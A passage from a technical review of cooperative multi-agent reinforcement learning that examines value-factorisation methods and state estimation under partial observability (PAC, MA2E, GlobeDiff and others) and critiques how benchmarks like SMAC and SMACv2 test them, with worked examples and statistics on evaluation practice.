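| Q*_i(s, a) − Q*_i(g(μ̂_i), a) | ≤ L × ( L_g × ‖μ̂_i − μ‖ + ‖g(μ) − s‖ ).

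The first term in the brackets comes from the agent's prediction and the second from the autoencoder. If the best action's value exceeds every other action's value by more than twice this bound, the agent still ranks it first.

That condition cannot hold in both states of the prize game. Agent 1 has the same history in both, so it decodes the same state. This estimate must differ from at least one of the true states by at least half the distance between them. The left box's value changes by 10 between the states, so twice the bound is at least 10 in the state where the estimate is that far off. The better box leads by exactly 10, so the condition fails there. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee when the history lacks the decisive information.

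Another theorem states that greedy agents reach the "globally optimal" joint action under monotonic mixing. It repeats the argument for QMIX in the first section, so the action maximises the learned joint value but may not earn the highest return.

### PAC

PAC, which Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2022, gives the utilities information from teammates during training and then trains separate policies that act without it. It begins with an unrestricted joint network like the one in Weighted QMIX. To predict agent i's best action, PAC holds the teammates' actions fixed and picks

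û_i = argmax over a_i of Q̂(s, h, a_i, a_−i),

where a_−i stands for the teammates' actions. This takes N × k evaluations instead of k^N, but it can miss actions that pay off only if two agents change together. In the game with payoffs of 8, −12 and 0, if both agents currently play B, the best reply for each is B or C, and the search never finds (A, A).

Another network encodes each agent's observation as a short random message m_i. Its training objective, an information bottleneck, rewards messages that help predict the teammates' best actions and penalises any other information they carry about the observation. The agents' utilities take these messages as input, and a monotonic mixer combines the utilities using the weights from optimistic Weighted QMIX.

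Each agent also has a policy network that receives only local information. PAC trains it to choose actions with a high joint value and rewards it for keeping its choices varied. A "counterfactual" loss pushes the policy towards the predicted best action by comparing that action's utility with those of the other actions. Only the policies run during play.

#### Correct values, unchanged limits

In the two-state game, the messages can give agent 1's utility network the state that agent 2 sees. Agent 1's utilities for A, B and C were 0.7, −2.0 and −2.1 in state 1, and −1.2, 1.6 and −1.8 in state 2. The mixer could therefore assign the best joint action its correct value of 4.0 in both states, which QMIX could not do.

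Agent 1's policy does not receive the messages, so it must act the same way in both states. As calculated earlier, the team cannot average more than 2 with such a policy.

PAC's estimates may not even lead the policies to that 2. Its mixer values A above B for agent 2 in both states, whatever agent 1 does. When agent 1 plays A in state 2, for example, the mixer values agent 2's A at −1.8 and its B at −2.5, but the true payoffs are −2 and 0. If the policies simply maximised these estimates, agent 2 would always play A, and the team would average 1, as with QMIX, whether agent 1 chose A or B. The counterfactual loss might correct this, because the unrestricted network learned the payoffs almost exactly. Zhou and colleagues report the value tables for this game but not what the policies earned.

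The training targets also rely on information that the policies lack, because they use the joint action that the utilities select using the messages. In the prize game, PAC could learn a value of 10 for a team that can earn at most 6, a larger overestimate than QMIX's 8.

#### Results from 2022

Zhou and colleagues tested PAC on a predator-prey game with eight predators that each saw a five-by-five area. Without a penalty for failed captures, PAC matched the best methods but learned a little more slowly. With a penalty of 2, only PAC and Weighted QMIX learned a usable policy. Both methods use an unrestricted joint network and the same weighting, so this result does not show that PAC's messages helped.

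On six SMAC maps, with four runs each, PAC generally won more battles or learned faster than QMIX, Weighted QMIX and several actor-critic methods. Its clearest leads were on 3s_vs_5z and 6h_vs_8z. In an ablation on MMM2, the full method won 87% of battles, compared with 80% when the bonus for varied choices had a fixed weight. Removing both the message loss and the counterfactual loss lowered the win rate much more, and removing the unrestricted network as well lowered it the most. PAC's results varied more between runs than those of value-based methods. The 2025 papers on LIMARL and MA2E did not compare their methods with PAC.

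### Learning a distribution over states

A single estimate of the hidden state can leave out how uncertain an agent is. In *Belief States for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, Pritz and Leung (2025) instead trained each agent to estimate a belief, which is a probability distribution over the hidden state.

In the first stage, the agents act at random while the simulator records the true states. A conditional variational autoencoder learns from these records to generate states that fit a given history. In the second stage, each agent averages several samples from the autoencoder, each with a mean and a variance, and learns its action values from this average and its current observation. This stage uses neither the true state nor a mixer. Each agent learns on its own with a form of Q-learning that assumes its teammates act optimally and the environment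 is deterministic.

One of the four test games, Oracle, has treasures in three corners of a grid, but only one is worth anything. Visiting the fourth corner reveals which one for a single step. Before the visit, the belief had a high variance and a mean near the midpoint of the three treasures, where there is no treasure. After the visit, it clearly identified the corner with the valuable treasure.

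Across three runs, the belief-based agents did better than two methods with ordinary recurrent networks in Oracle and in two grid-exploration games. They did poorly in HoneyComb, where two of the ten agents know which fields give higher rewards and the other eight have to follow them. The informed agents' movements could reveal the better fields, but not in the pretraining data, where all agents moved at random.

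HoneyComb shows that the information in a history depends on how teammates behave. Once the informed agents head for the good fields, their movements become evidence of where those fields are, which an estimator trained on random play will miss. Retraining the estimator as the agents learn, as LIMARL does, might solve this if the informed agents learn to go to the good fields first.

### Reconstructing teammates' trajectories

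*MA2E* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) estimates teammates' observations and actions rather than the state. A transformer receives the last few observations and actions of every agent, with the records of some randomly chosen agents masked, and learns to fill in the missing records. During play, each agent masks every record but its own. An attention layer then combines the reconstructed records for the current step and passes the result to the agent's utility network.

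This choice of target may explain why MA2E's estimates were flat in state 2 of the three-state game. The teammate's observation is the same in states 1 and 2 and its actions were random, so an agent could not use even a perfect reconstruction of the teammate's current record to tell the two states apart.

Kang and colleagues compared QMIX plus MA2E with three methods whose agents communicate during play. The table shows the average percentage of SMAC battles won over three runs, after 1 million steps on 2c_vs_64zg and 2 million on the other maps:

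| Map | QMIX + MA2E | MAIC | QMIX-att | CommFormer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3s_vs_5z | 99 | 86 | 41 | 6 |
| 2c_vs_64zg | 97 | 76 | 34 | 59 |
| 5m_vs_6m | 48 | 69 | 81 | 61 |
| corridor | 91 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| 6h_vs_8z | 53 | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| MMM2 | 79 | 97 | 20 | 0 |

The communicating agents have access to more information, so where MA2E does better, its agents must learn more easily from what they have. MA2E loses this advantage on a seventh map, 1o_2r_vs_4r. A scout starts next to the enemy, while two attackers start elsewhere and cannot see the enemy, and the attackers' histories contain no clue to what the scout sees. On this map, communicating agents won more often than MA2E's agents, which did no worse than plain QMIX.

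The reconstructions are also rough. On 3s_vs_5z, training reduced one agent's average error in inferring another's observation from 0.57 to 0.36. The first figure comes from an untrained network, so always predicting the average observation might also have reduced the error. Kang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that MA2E can infer information similar to the full state. Their stronger evidence is that MA2E's win rates on four maps resembled those of agents that received full observations.

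### What the estimates cost

GlobeDiff, the newest of these methods, uses a diffusion model, which generates a possible state by starting from random noise and removing the noise in several steps. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *GlobeDiff*, tested it with MAPPO on versions of SMAC and SMACv2 that hide the enemies' types and health. The methods differ in what they require:

| Method | Information needed in training | Preparation | Extra work during play |
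|---|---|---|---|
| LIMARL | True state | Train the encoder and estimator, then retrain as needed | One recurrent network |
| PAC | True state and all agents' observations | None | None |
| Belief states | True state, in pretraining only | Random play with recorded states | Several samples per step |
| MA2E | All agents' observations and actions | Random play | One transformer |
| GlobeDiff | True state | Train on stored data, then update | Several denoising steps; in SMACv2, teammates' observations too |

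Pretraining and slower steps can offset the time saved by learning in fewer steps. On 3s_vs_5z, MA2E reached its final performance in 2.03 million steps, against 3.52 million for QMIX, but each step took longer. MA2E took 17.8 hours in total, including 0.77 hours of pretraining, and QMIX took 18.2. On 2c_vs_64zg, both took 8.8 hours. MA2E therefore mainly reduces the simulated experience needed, which matters most when the simulator is slow.

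Even a perfect estimator makes errors when the history is ambiguous. Yang and colleagues prove that GlobeDiff's expected squared error is at most

2 × W² + 4 × Var(s | x),

where W measures how far the learned distribution is from the true one, and Var(s | x) is the spread of the states that fit the agent's input x. Training can reduce only W. If W is zero, the actual error is 2 × Var(s | x), twice the error from always predicting the average state. A sampled state is at least a possible one, which an average may not be.

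In the SMACv2 tests, GlobeDiff's agents received each other's observations, which can supply information missing from their own. But MAPPO did worse on some maps when its policies received the same observations directly, so part of GlobeDiff's advantage comes from how it processes them. When a simpler network or a variational autoencoder replaced the diffusion model, the method did not significantly outperform plain MAPPO on most maps.

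An estimate is riskier if the agents learn to act on the true state and receive the estimate only during play. Liang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Reconstruction-Guided Policy*, describe this as the usual practice in earlier work, and GlobeDiff also trains its policies on the true state, to save computation. In the prize variant where opening the wrong box costs 20 points, such a policy learns to open the correct box every time and never to walk away. Suppose that the estimator then samples left 60% of the time and right 40%, exactly as it should. The sample matches the truth with probability 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52, and the team earns

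0.52 × 10 + 0.48 × (−20) = −4.4

on average. Acting on the most likely state would lose only 2, and walking away would lose nothing. VDN's agents would learn to walk away if they trained with the estimate as an input.

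## How the corrections are tested

Most papers on these corrections report that a new method wins more StarCraft battles than QMIX. Better-aligned utilities could explain the gain, but so could a larger network, better-chosen settings, more information during play, or luck in a small number of training runs. Researchers have to rule out these other explanations before they can credit the gain to the correction.

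A test of a correction needs a task in which the error lowers the team's reward, and a comparison that separates this error from others. A method that repairs action rankings should still help when every agent sees the full state. A method that helps agents use their histories should stop helping once their current observations contain everything they need. Sharing observations between teammates should help only when a teammate sees something that the agent receiving the observation cannot infer.

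### What the test beds hide

| Test bed | What an agent cannot see | What is random | What studies measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix games | Usually nothing; in some games, the state | The state, in some games | Learned values of the joint actions, and whether the agents choose the best one |
| Predator-prey | Anything outside a small window, such as five by five squares | The prey's moves, in the basic version | Return |
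| Box Pushing | Everything except the cell in front | The agents' exploration | Return |
| SMAC | Units beyond a fixed sight range | Very little, as teams and starting positions stay the same | Battles won |
| SMACv2 | Units beyond a range that depends on the unit's type | Unit types and starting positions | Battles won, or return |
| MessySMAC | The same as in SMAC, with errors in some observations | Observation errors and the opening moves | Battles won |

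In a matrix game, the best joint action is known, so a wrong ranking is easy to spot. But the game's designer also decides how strong the error is. *Rethinking the Implementation Tricks and Monotonicity Constraint in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, from 2021, gives a game that pays 12 if both agents choose A, −12 if only one does, and 0 otherwise. QMIX ranked the wrong actions first. With −0.5 in place of −12, it found the best pair, which was still A for both agents. If the partner acts at random, this change raises the average payoff of A from −4 to 3.67, and that of any other action only from −4 to −0.17. A method that solves the first version can repair such an error, but this result doesn't show how often the error occurs in larger tasks.

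The penalty for catching the prey alone plays the same role in predator-prey. Raising it while keeping the agents' window fixed tests for ranking errors. A test for missing information would change the window instead. In some versions of the task, the methods score almost the same. The same 2021 paper reports a score of 40 for QMIX and 39 each for VDN, QPLEX and Weighted QMIX in a version where two predators had to catch the prey together.

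The agents observe far less in Box Pushing, but their return also rises when they push small boxes separately, so the return does not isolate cooperation. Counting how often the team delivers the large box would measure cooperation more directly.

### Winning at SMAC without looking

If every battle starts the same way and each action always has the same effect, a team needs no observations. It can replay a fixed sequence of actions, so what the agents fail to see can't reduce their reward. In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) tested how close SMAC comes to this. They used MAPPO and QMIX to train blind agents, which received only the time step and their own identity number, and compared them with agents that also received the usual observations. Both algorithms could still use the global state during training.

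MAPPO's blind agents did as well as agents that could see on several maps, including bane_vs_bane, 3s5z, 1c3s5z and 2s3z. On 8m_vs_9m and 27m_vs_30m they won many battles, but clearly fewer than the agents that could see. They learned nothing on 2c_vs_64zg, although QMIX's blind agents did well there. The only maps where neither algorithm found a good blind policy were 3s5z_vs_3s6z, corridor, 6h_vs_8z and 5m_vs_6m.

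Results on most SMAC maps are therefore weak evidence about partial observability. For example, Khan and colleagues used 3s5z for the test meant to simulate the fog of war. A new method may learn faster or more reliably than QMIX on such a map, but overcoming a lack of information cannot be the reason. Results on the four remaining maps are better evidence, though still not conclusive, because an agent may have to react to the enemies it sees without needing to know about any it does not see.

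Ellis and colleagues also tried to predict the joint values of trained QMIX networks from the time step alone, hiding every feature of the state and the observations. The typical error was 5–10% of the average value for most of an episode and peaked at about 15%. They concluded that the observations hardly affect the values. This is weaker evidence than the blind agents' win rates, because an agent's choice depends on differences between the values of actions. If the right action is worth 10 and the wrong one 9.7, a 5% error is larger than the difference.

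### SMACv2 and its harder setting

Ellis and colleagues made three changes in SMACv2:

- They draw each team at random from three types of unit, with fixed probabilities.
- They randomise the starting positions. The two sides either mirror each other across the map, or the enemies surround the team along four diagonals.
- They replace the fixed sight and attack ranges with each unit's real ranges from StarCraft II, except that the attack range is never below 2.

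Blind agents failed on every SMACv2 map, so the new version does require agents to use their observations. In the same tests, IPPO, in which each agent has its own critic, did almost exactly as well as MAPPO, whose critic receives the global state.

An agent can need its observations to act well without lacking information that other agents have. Ellis and colleagues call partial observability meaningful when one agent sees something that matters for another agent's choice, and the other agent neither knows it nor can infer it. They argue that SMAC has little of this because units start close together and can see further than they can shoot, so an agent can approach any enemy it sees and attack.

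The original prize game meets this definition, because agent 2 sees the prize and agent 1 needs to know where it is. But a benchmark based only on this definition would miss two errors from earlier sections, because it would exclude the games in which they occurred. In the three-state game, each agent could infer the state from its own history, but QMIX's agents did not. In the variant of the prize game where neither agent could see the prize, giving the state to the mixer led agent 1 to gamble.

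Ellis and colleagues added the extended partial observability challenge to create meaningful partial observability. The first agent to spot an enemy can always see that enemy within range. For every other agent, a single random draw determines whether it can see that enemy for the rest of the battle, with probability p that it can. Setting p = 1 hides nothing extra, while p = 0, the setting they recommend, means only the first agent ever sees the enemy.

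QMIX and MAPPO came close to solving some of the tasks at p = 1 but struggled at p = 0, and did little better at p = 0.5. Only p changed, so this comparison isolates the effect of hiding enemies much better than a comparison between maps would. Each setting had three training runs.

Changing p made little difference until Ellis and colleagues made two further changes. They removed the list of available actions that SMAC normally gives each agent. The list includes an attack only if the target is within range, so it can reveal an enemy that the agent's observation leaves out. They also had to give the team six units against five, because with equal numbers the agents struggled with more basic problems. A similar leak of information may affect the experiment by Hong and colleagues, whose agents had a sight range of zero but still knew their available actions.

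The gap between p = 0 and p = 1 was smaller for QMIX than for MAPPO. Ellis and colleagues suggest that QMIX may make better use of the global state, but it may instead have gained less from the extra sightings at p = 1. Knowing the best return that local observations allow at each value of p would help decide between these explanations, but nobody knows it for StarCraft.

### MessySMAC

In 2023, Phan and colleagues added randomness to the original SMAC maps to create MessySMAC. The units take ten random steps before each episode begins, and the enemy can attack them during these steps. After that, each observation has a 15% chance of having all its measured values negated, so that 0.4 becomes −0.4. Researchers can adjust the number of random steps and the chance of negation to compare the same map at several levels of uncertainty.

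Phan and colleagues varied each setting separately, with 20 runs per configuration. They divided each win rate by the highest that any configuration reached on that map, so that easy maps would not dominate the average. AERIAL kept its lead on average, and it was the best method on most maps once the error rate reached 15% or the number of random steps reached ten. This pattern is stronger evidence that AERIAL helps with uncertainty than a lead at a single setting would be.

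Negating the observations may remove less information than it appears to. SMAC's observations include quantities such as health, which are never negative. If all the values change sign together, an agent can detect the error from a negative health reading and undo it by reversing the signs. The agents have to learn to do this, but they lose no information. Deleting observations at random would be a better test of missing information.

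### An audit of 37 scenarios

In *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) report the largest check of whether benchmarks require agents to deal with hidden information. They trained IPPO and MAPPO on 37 scenarios from five suites, with ten runs per configuration. MPE has simple movement and signalling tasks, SMAX has battles in the style of SMAC and SMACv2, and MaBrax has simulated robots whose parts different agents control. Hanabi is a card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own, and Overcooked is the cooking game described earlier.

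To see whether memory helps, Tessera and colleagues compared agents with recurrent networks against agents that used only their latest observation. They counted memory as useful if it raised the return significantly and the agents' histories helped predict their actions. Histories helped predict actions in all 37 scenarios, but memory met both conditions in only 16 (43%). A second probe, for private information, was positive in 26 scenarios.

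| Suite | Scenarios | Memory was useful | Private-information probe positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPE | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| SMAX, SMAC maps | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| SMAX, SMACv2 maps | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| MaBrax | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Hanabi | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Overcooked, version 1 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Overcooked, version 2 | 11 | 0 | 9 |
| All | 37 | 16 | 26 |

Tessera and colleagues conclude that success on these benchmarks rarely requires agents to infer hidden states from their histories and coordinate on local information, but the overall figure depends heavily on the mix of scenarios. Overcooked supplies 16 of the 37, and five of those come from its first version, which is fully observable, so memory should not help there. Without those five, memory was useful in half of the scenarios, including all twelve StarCraft-style maps, the kind on which researchers have tested most of the corrections.

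Memory may have helped the agents on those maps without letting them infer anything hidden. A recurrent network can count time steps, and a blind agent needs only the time step to play a fixed sequence of actions. Memory could therefore raise the return even on a map that agents can win without observations. Giving the time step to the agents without memory would show how much of the advantage comes from counting.

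A negative result is also hard to interpret. Memory brought no significant gain in Hanabi, which Tessera and colleagues attribute to IPPO and MAPPO failing to use it well. They stress that the probes describe the behaviour these algorithms learned, and that other algorithms may behave differently. They did not audit VDN, QMIX or any other factorised method.

#### What the private-information probe measures

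The second probe estimates how much agent i's history reveals about agent j's action beyond what agent j's own history already reveals:

I( h_i ; a_j | h_j ).

The probe estimates the conditional mutual information between h_i and a_j given h_j, which is zero if h_i adds nothing to the prediction of a_j once h_j is known. Tessera and colleagues compared each estimate with a baseline computed after shuffling the order of each agent's actions within an episode. They counted the probe as positive if any agent's estimate exceeded the average baseline in any training configuration.

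The exact value should be zero in every scenario. A decentralised agent j chooses its action from its own history h_j, and any randomness in its choice is independent of its teammates, so once h_j is known, h_i cannot improve the prediction of agent j's action. In the prize game, for example, agent 1 always opens the left box, so agent 2's history adds no information about that choice.

The positive results must therefore come from how the probe approximates histories and estimates the quantity from limited data. An imperfect estimator captures only part of the link between agent j's history and its action, so agent i's history can seem to add information if it resembles agent j's. The baseline does not correct for this, because shuffling the actions also breaks that link.

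Tessera and colleagues cite Overcooked as validation of the probe because the share of positive results rises from 20% in the first version to 82% in the second, which deliberately hides information from teammates. The probe responds to some difference between the versions, but it does not measure whether agents lack information that their teammates have.

### Tuning the baseline

On the maps where observations matter most, the learning algorithm's settings also matter a great deal. *Rethinking the Implementation Tricks and Monotonicity Constraint in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* compared QMIX with a version tuned separately for each map. The table shows the paper's best median percentages of battles won beside the blind agents' results.

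| Map | Blind agents | QMIX before tuning | QMIX after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3s5z | As good as agents that see | 100 | 100 |
| bane_vs_bane | As good as agents that see | 100 | 100 |
| 2c_vs_64zg | Good, with QMIX | 100 | 100 |
| 27m_vs_30m | Good, but worse than agents that see | 56 | 100 |
| 5m_vs_6m | Poor | 84 | 90 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | Poor | 3 | 93 |
| corridor | Poor | 0 | 100 |
| 6h_vs_8z | Poor | 0 | 93 |

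On three of the four maps where blind agents fail, tuning raised QMIX's win rate from almost zero to at least 93%. A new method that beats an untuned QMIX on these maps may therefore improve on it no more than tuning would. Kharrat and colleagues guarded against this by comparing LIMARL with a tuned QMIX on four maps.

Individual settings had large effects. Changing the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight updates) raised the win rate on corridor by 100 percentage points when the program collected episodes in parallel. A longer period of random exploration added 38 points on 6h_vs_8z. Widening QMIX's networks from 64 to 256 units added 18 points on 3s5z_vs_3s6z, and widening the agents' recurrent networks helped more than widening the mixer. Matching network sizes is therefore especially important when testing methods such as LIMARL and MA2E, which add networks inside the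 agents.

The same paper then tuned several other methods in the same way. Median win rates, averaged over nine hard SMAC maps, were 94.3% for QMIX, 92.7% for Qatten, 91.9% for QPLEX, 90.4% for VDN and 89.8% for Weighted QMIX. It concludes that QMIX outperforms its successors and that monotonic mixing speeds up learning on these tasks.

The ranking of the methods is uncertain because the differences are small, each median comes from only five runs, and the search used two of the nine maps. The paper also cut QPLEX's mixer from 476,000 parameters to 152,000 to bring it closer to QMIX's 41,000, which may have reduced QPLEX's performance.

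VDN's result is more informative. A tuned VDN wins about 90% of these battles, so its simple sum and the agents' limited view together account for losses in at most about 10%, which leaves little for any correction to recover. The paper suggests that SMAC suits factorisation because its reward comes mainly from damage to enemies, which divides naturally among the agents. Results on SMAC are therefore weak evidence about ranking errors as well as missing information.

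### Runs, averages and the choice of maps

Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL*, examined 75 papers published between 2016 and 2022. A third of them gave no measure of uncertainty. About 40% of those from 2021 had no ablation, so they could not show which part of a method caused its gain. QMIX's reported win rate on MMM2 differed between papers even when they used the same SMAC version, training time and reported settings.

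The choice of maps can change a conclusion. Gorsane and colleagues reanalysed the original SMAC data, which had five runs of each method on 14 maps, and confirmed that QMIX was better than VDN. They then kept only two easy, two medium and two hard maps, a typical selection in published work. QMIX's lead disappeared, and VDN seemed to learn faster. The two hard maps were corridor and 6h_vs_8z, where neither method won any battles in those early tests, so a third of the selection could not have shown a difference.

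Chance can easily make one method look better than another when each is run only a few times. Suppose each method's win rate has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between runs. With n runs of each method, the standard error of the difference between their average win rates is 10 × √(2/n) points, which is 8.2 for three runs, 6.3 for five and 3.2 for twenty. A 5-point lead with five runs of each is therefore smaller than the standard error.

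Gorsane and colleagues recommend two tools from earlier work on single agents. The interquartile mean discards the lowest and highest quarters of the results and averages the rest. For eight runs with win rates of 0, 70, 80, 80, 90, 90, 100 and 100, the ordinary mean is 76.25 and the interquartile mean is 85. A stratified bootstrap estimates the uncertainty in this average. It repeatedly draws runs at random from each task's results, with replacement, recalculates the average each time and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of those averages.

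Baisero and colleagues used both tools when they pooled their SMACv2 runs. Pooling gives a more precise average over the nine scenarios, but each scenario still has only five runs per method. They also reported ordinary means, which include occasional failures that the interquartile mean can leave out, such as the run that won nothing in the example above. Such failures matter for methods like QTRAN and Q+FIX, whose agents may never settle on a ranking when information is missing.

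### What a decisive test would measure

A stronger test of a correction would combine four steps:

1. Keep the task and the rewards fixed, and vary only what the agents can see.
2. Compare the team's return with that of the best decentralised policy, wherever someone can compute it.
3. Give the competing methods networks of equal size and the same tuning effort.
4. Measure how often the agents' greedy actions form the best joint action.

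The second step separates factorisation loss from information loss. For Dec-Tiger, Phan and colleagues took the best decentralised return from an exact planning algorithm. QMIX fell almost 20 points short of that return and AERIAL about 5 points short, and missing information cannot explain either shortfall.

A centralised reference cannot make this separation. *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* compares learned policies for maintaining four deteriorating components at the lowest cost with a near-optimal planner that has all the agents' observations. The average loss across its decentralised algorithms, which include value-factorisation methods, was 0.3% when the system needed all four components to work and 10.3% when it needed only one.

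The paper attributes the increase to coordination problems, but missing information could also contribute. If all four components have to work, a failed component needs repair whatever the condition of the others. If one is enough, the need for repair depends on whether another component still works, and an agent that knows only its own component's condition doesn't have that information. Computing the best decentralised policy for the same systems would show how much of the 10.3% the agents could have avoided.

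#### Why perfect agreement may be impossible

The fourth step has to use true values, because VDN's and QMIX's greedy actions always agree with their own learned joint value. It must also choose the best joint action given the joint history, as in the history-state IGM of Marchesini and colleagues, rather than given the state. In the prize variant with a penalty of 20, using the state would give the correct policy of walking away an agreement rate of 0%, and the policy of always opening the left box a rate of 60%.

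Even with the joint history as the standard, the rate can have a ceiling below 100%, because each agent has only its own part of that history. In the original prize game, agent 1 can agree with the best joint action at most 60% of the time. A higher rate is not always better either, as two games from an earlier section show:

| Game | Policy | Agreement with the best joint action | Average return |
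|---|---|---|---|
| Two states | QMIX | 50% | 1 |
| Two states | Best decentralised policy | 50% | 2 |
| Two rescuers, penalty of 20 | Each follows its own signal | 68% | −0.4 |
| Two rescuers, penalty of 20 | Both always enter the left door | 66% | 0 |

In the two-state game, QMIX plays the best joint action only in state 2, while the best decentralised policy plays it only in state 1. Both play it at the same rate, but QMIX's mistake in state 1 is worse than the decentralised policy's mistake in state 2.

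The rescuers' signals agree 68% of the time, and both rescuers should then enter the indicated door. If each follows their own signal, they always do so, but they separate whenever the signals differ. If both always enter the left door, they make the best choice when both signals point left (34% of the time) and when the signals differ (32%). They then match the best joint action 66% of the time, slightly less often than if they followed their signals, but they avoid the harmful splits.

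An experiment should therefore also record how much value each wrong joint action loses, and compare both figures with those of the best decentralised policy. In a one-step game, the value lost beyond what that policy loses is the factorisation loss.

#### How far published studies have gone

| Study | Varied what agents see in the same task | Reference for the return | Controlled network size | Measured agreement |
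|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ellis and colleagues | Yes, through p | None | Not needed, as they tested no correction | No |
| Phan and colleagues | Yes, through observation errors | Best decentralised policy, in Dec-Tiger only | No | No, but they described typical behaviour in Dec-Tiger |
| Marchesini and colleagues | No, they varied what the mixer sees | None | Yes, when they replaced the state with noise or zeros | No |
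| Baisero and colleagues | No | None | Partly, by reporting mixer sizes | No |

Other studies each took one step towards testing the corrections. Hong and colleagues varied the sight range on the same maps, and Gupta and colleagues matched network sizes when they replaced SACHI's attention layers. Son and colleagues measured agreement in games with random payoff tables, but those games were fully observable.

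Dec-Tiger is small enough to run all four steps on. A researcher could vary how often the agents hear the tiger on the correct side, from 50% to 100%, and recompute the best decentralised policy each time. At 100%, both agents know where the tiger is after listening once, so AERIAL should lose any advantage that comes from handling uncertainty. If AERIAL still beat an equally large QMIX at 100%, at least part of its advantage would have another cause.
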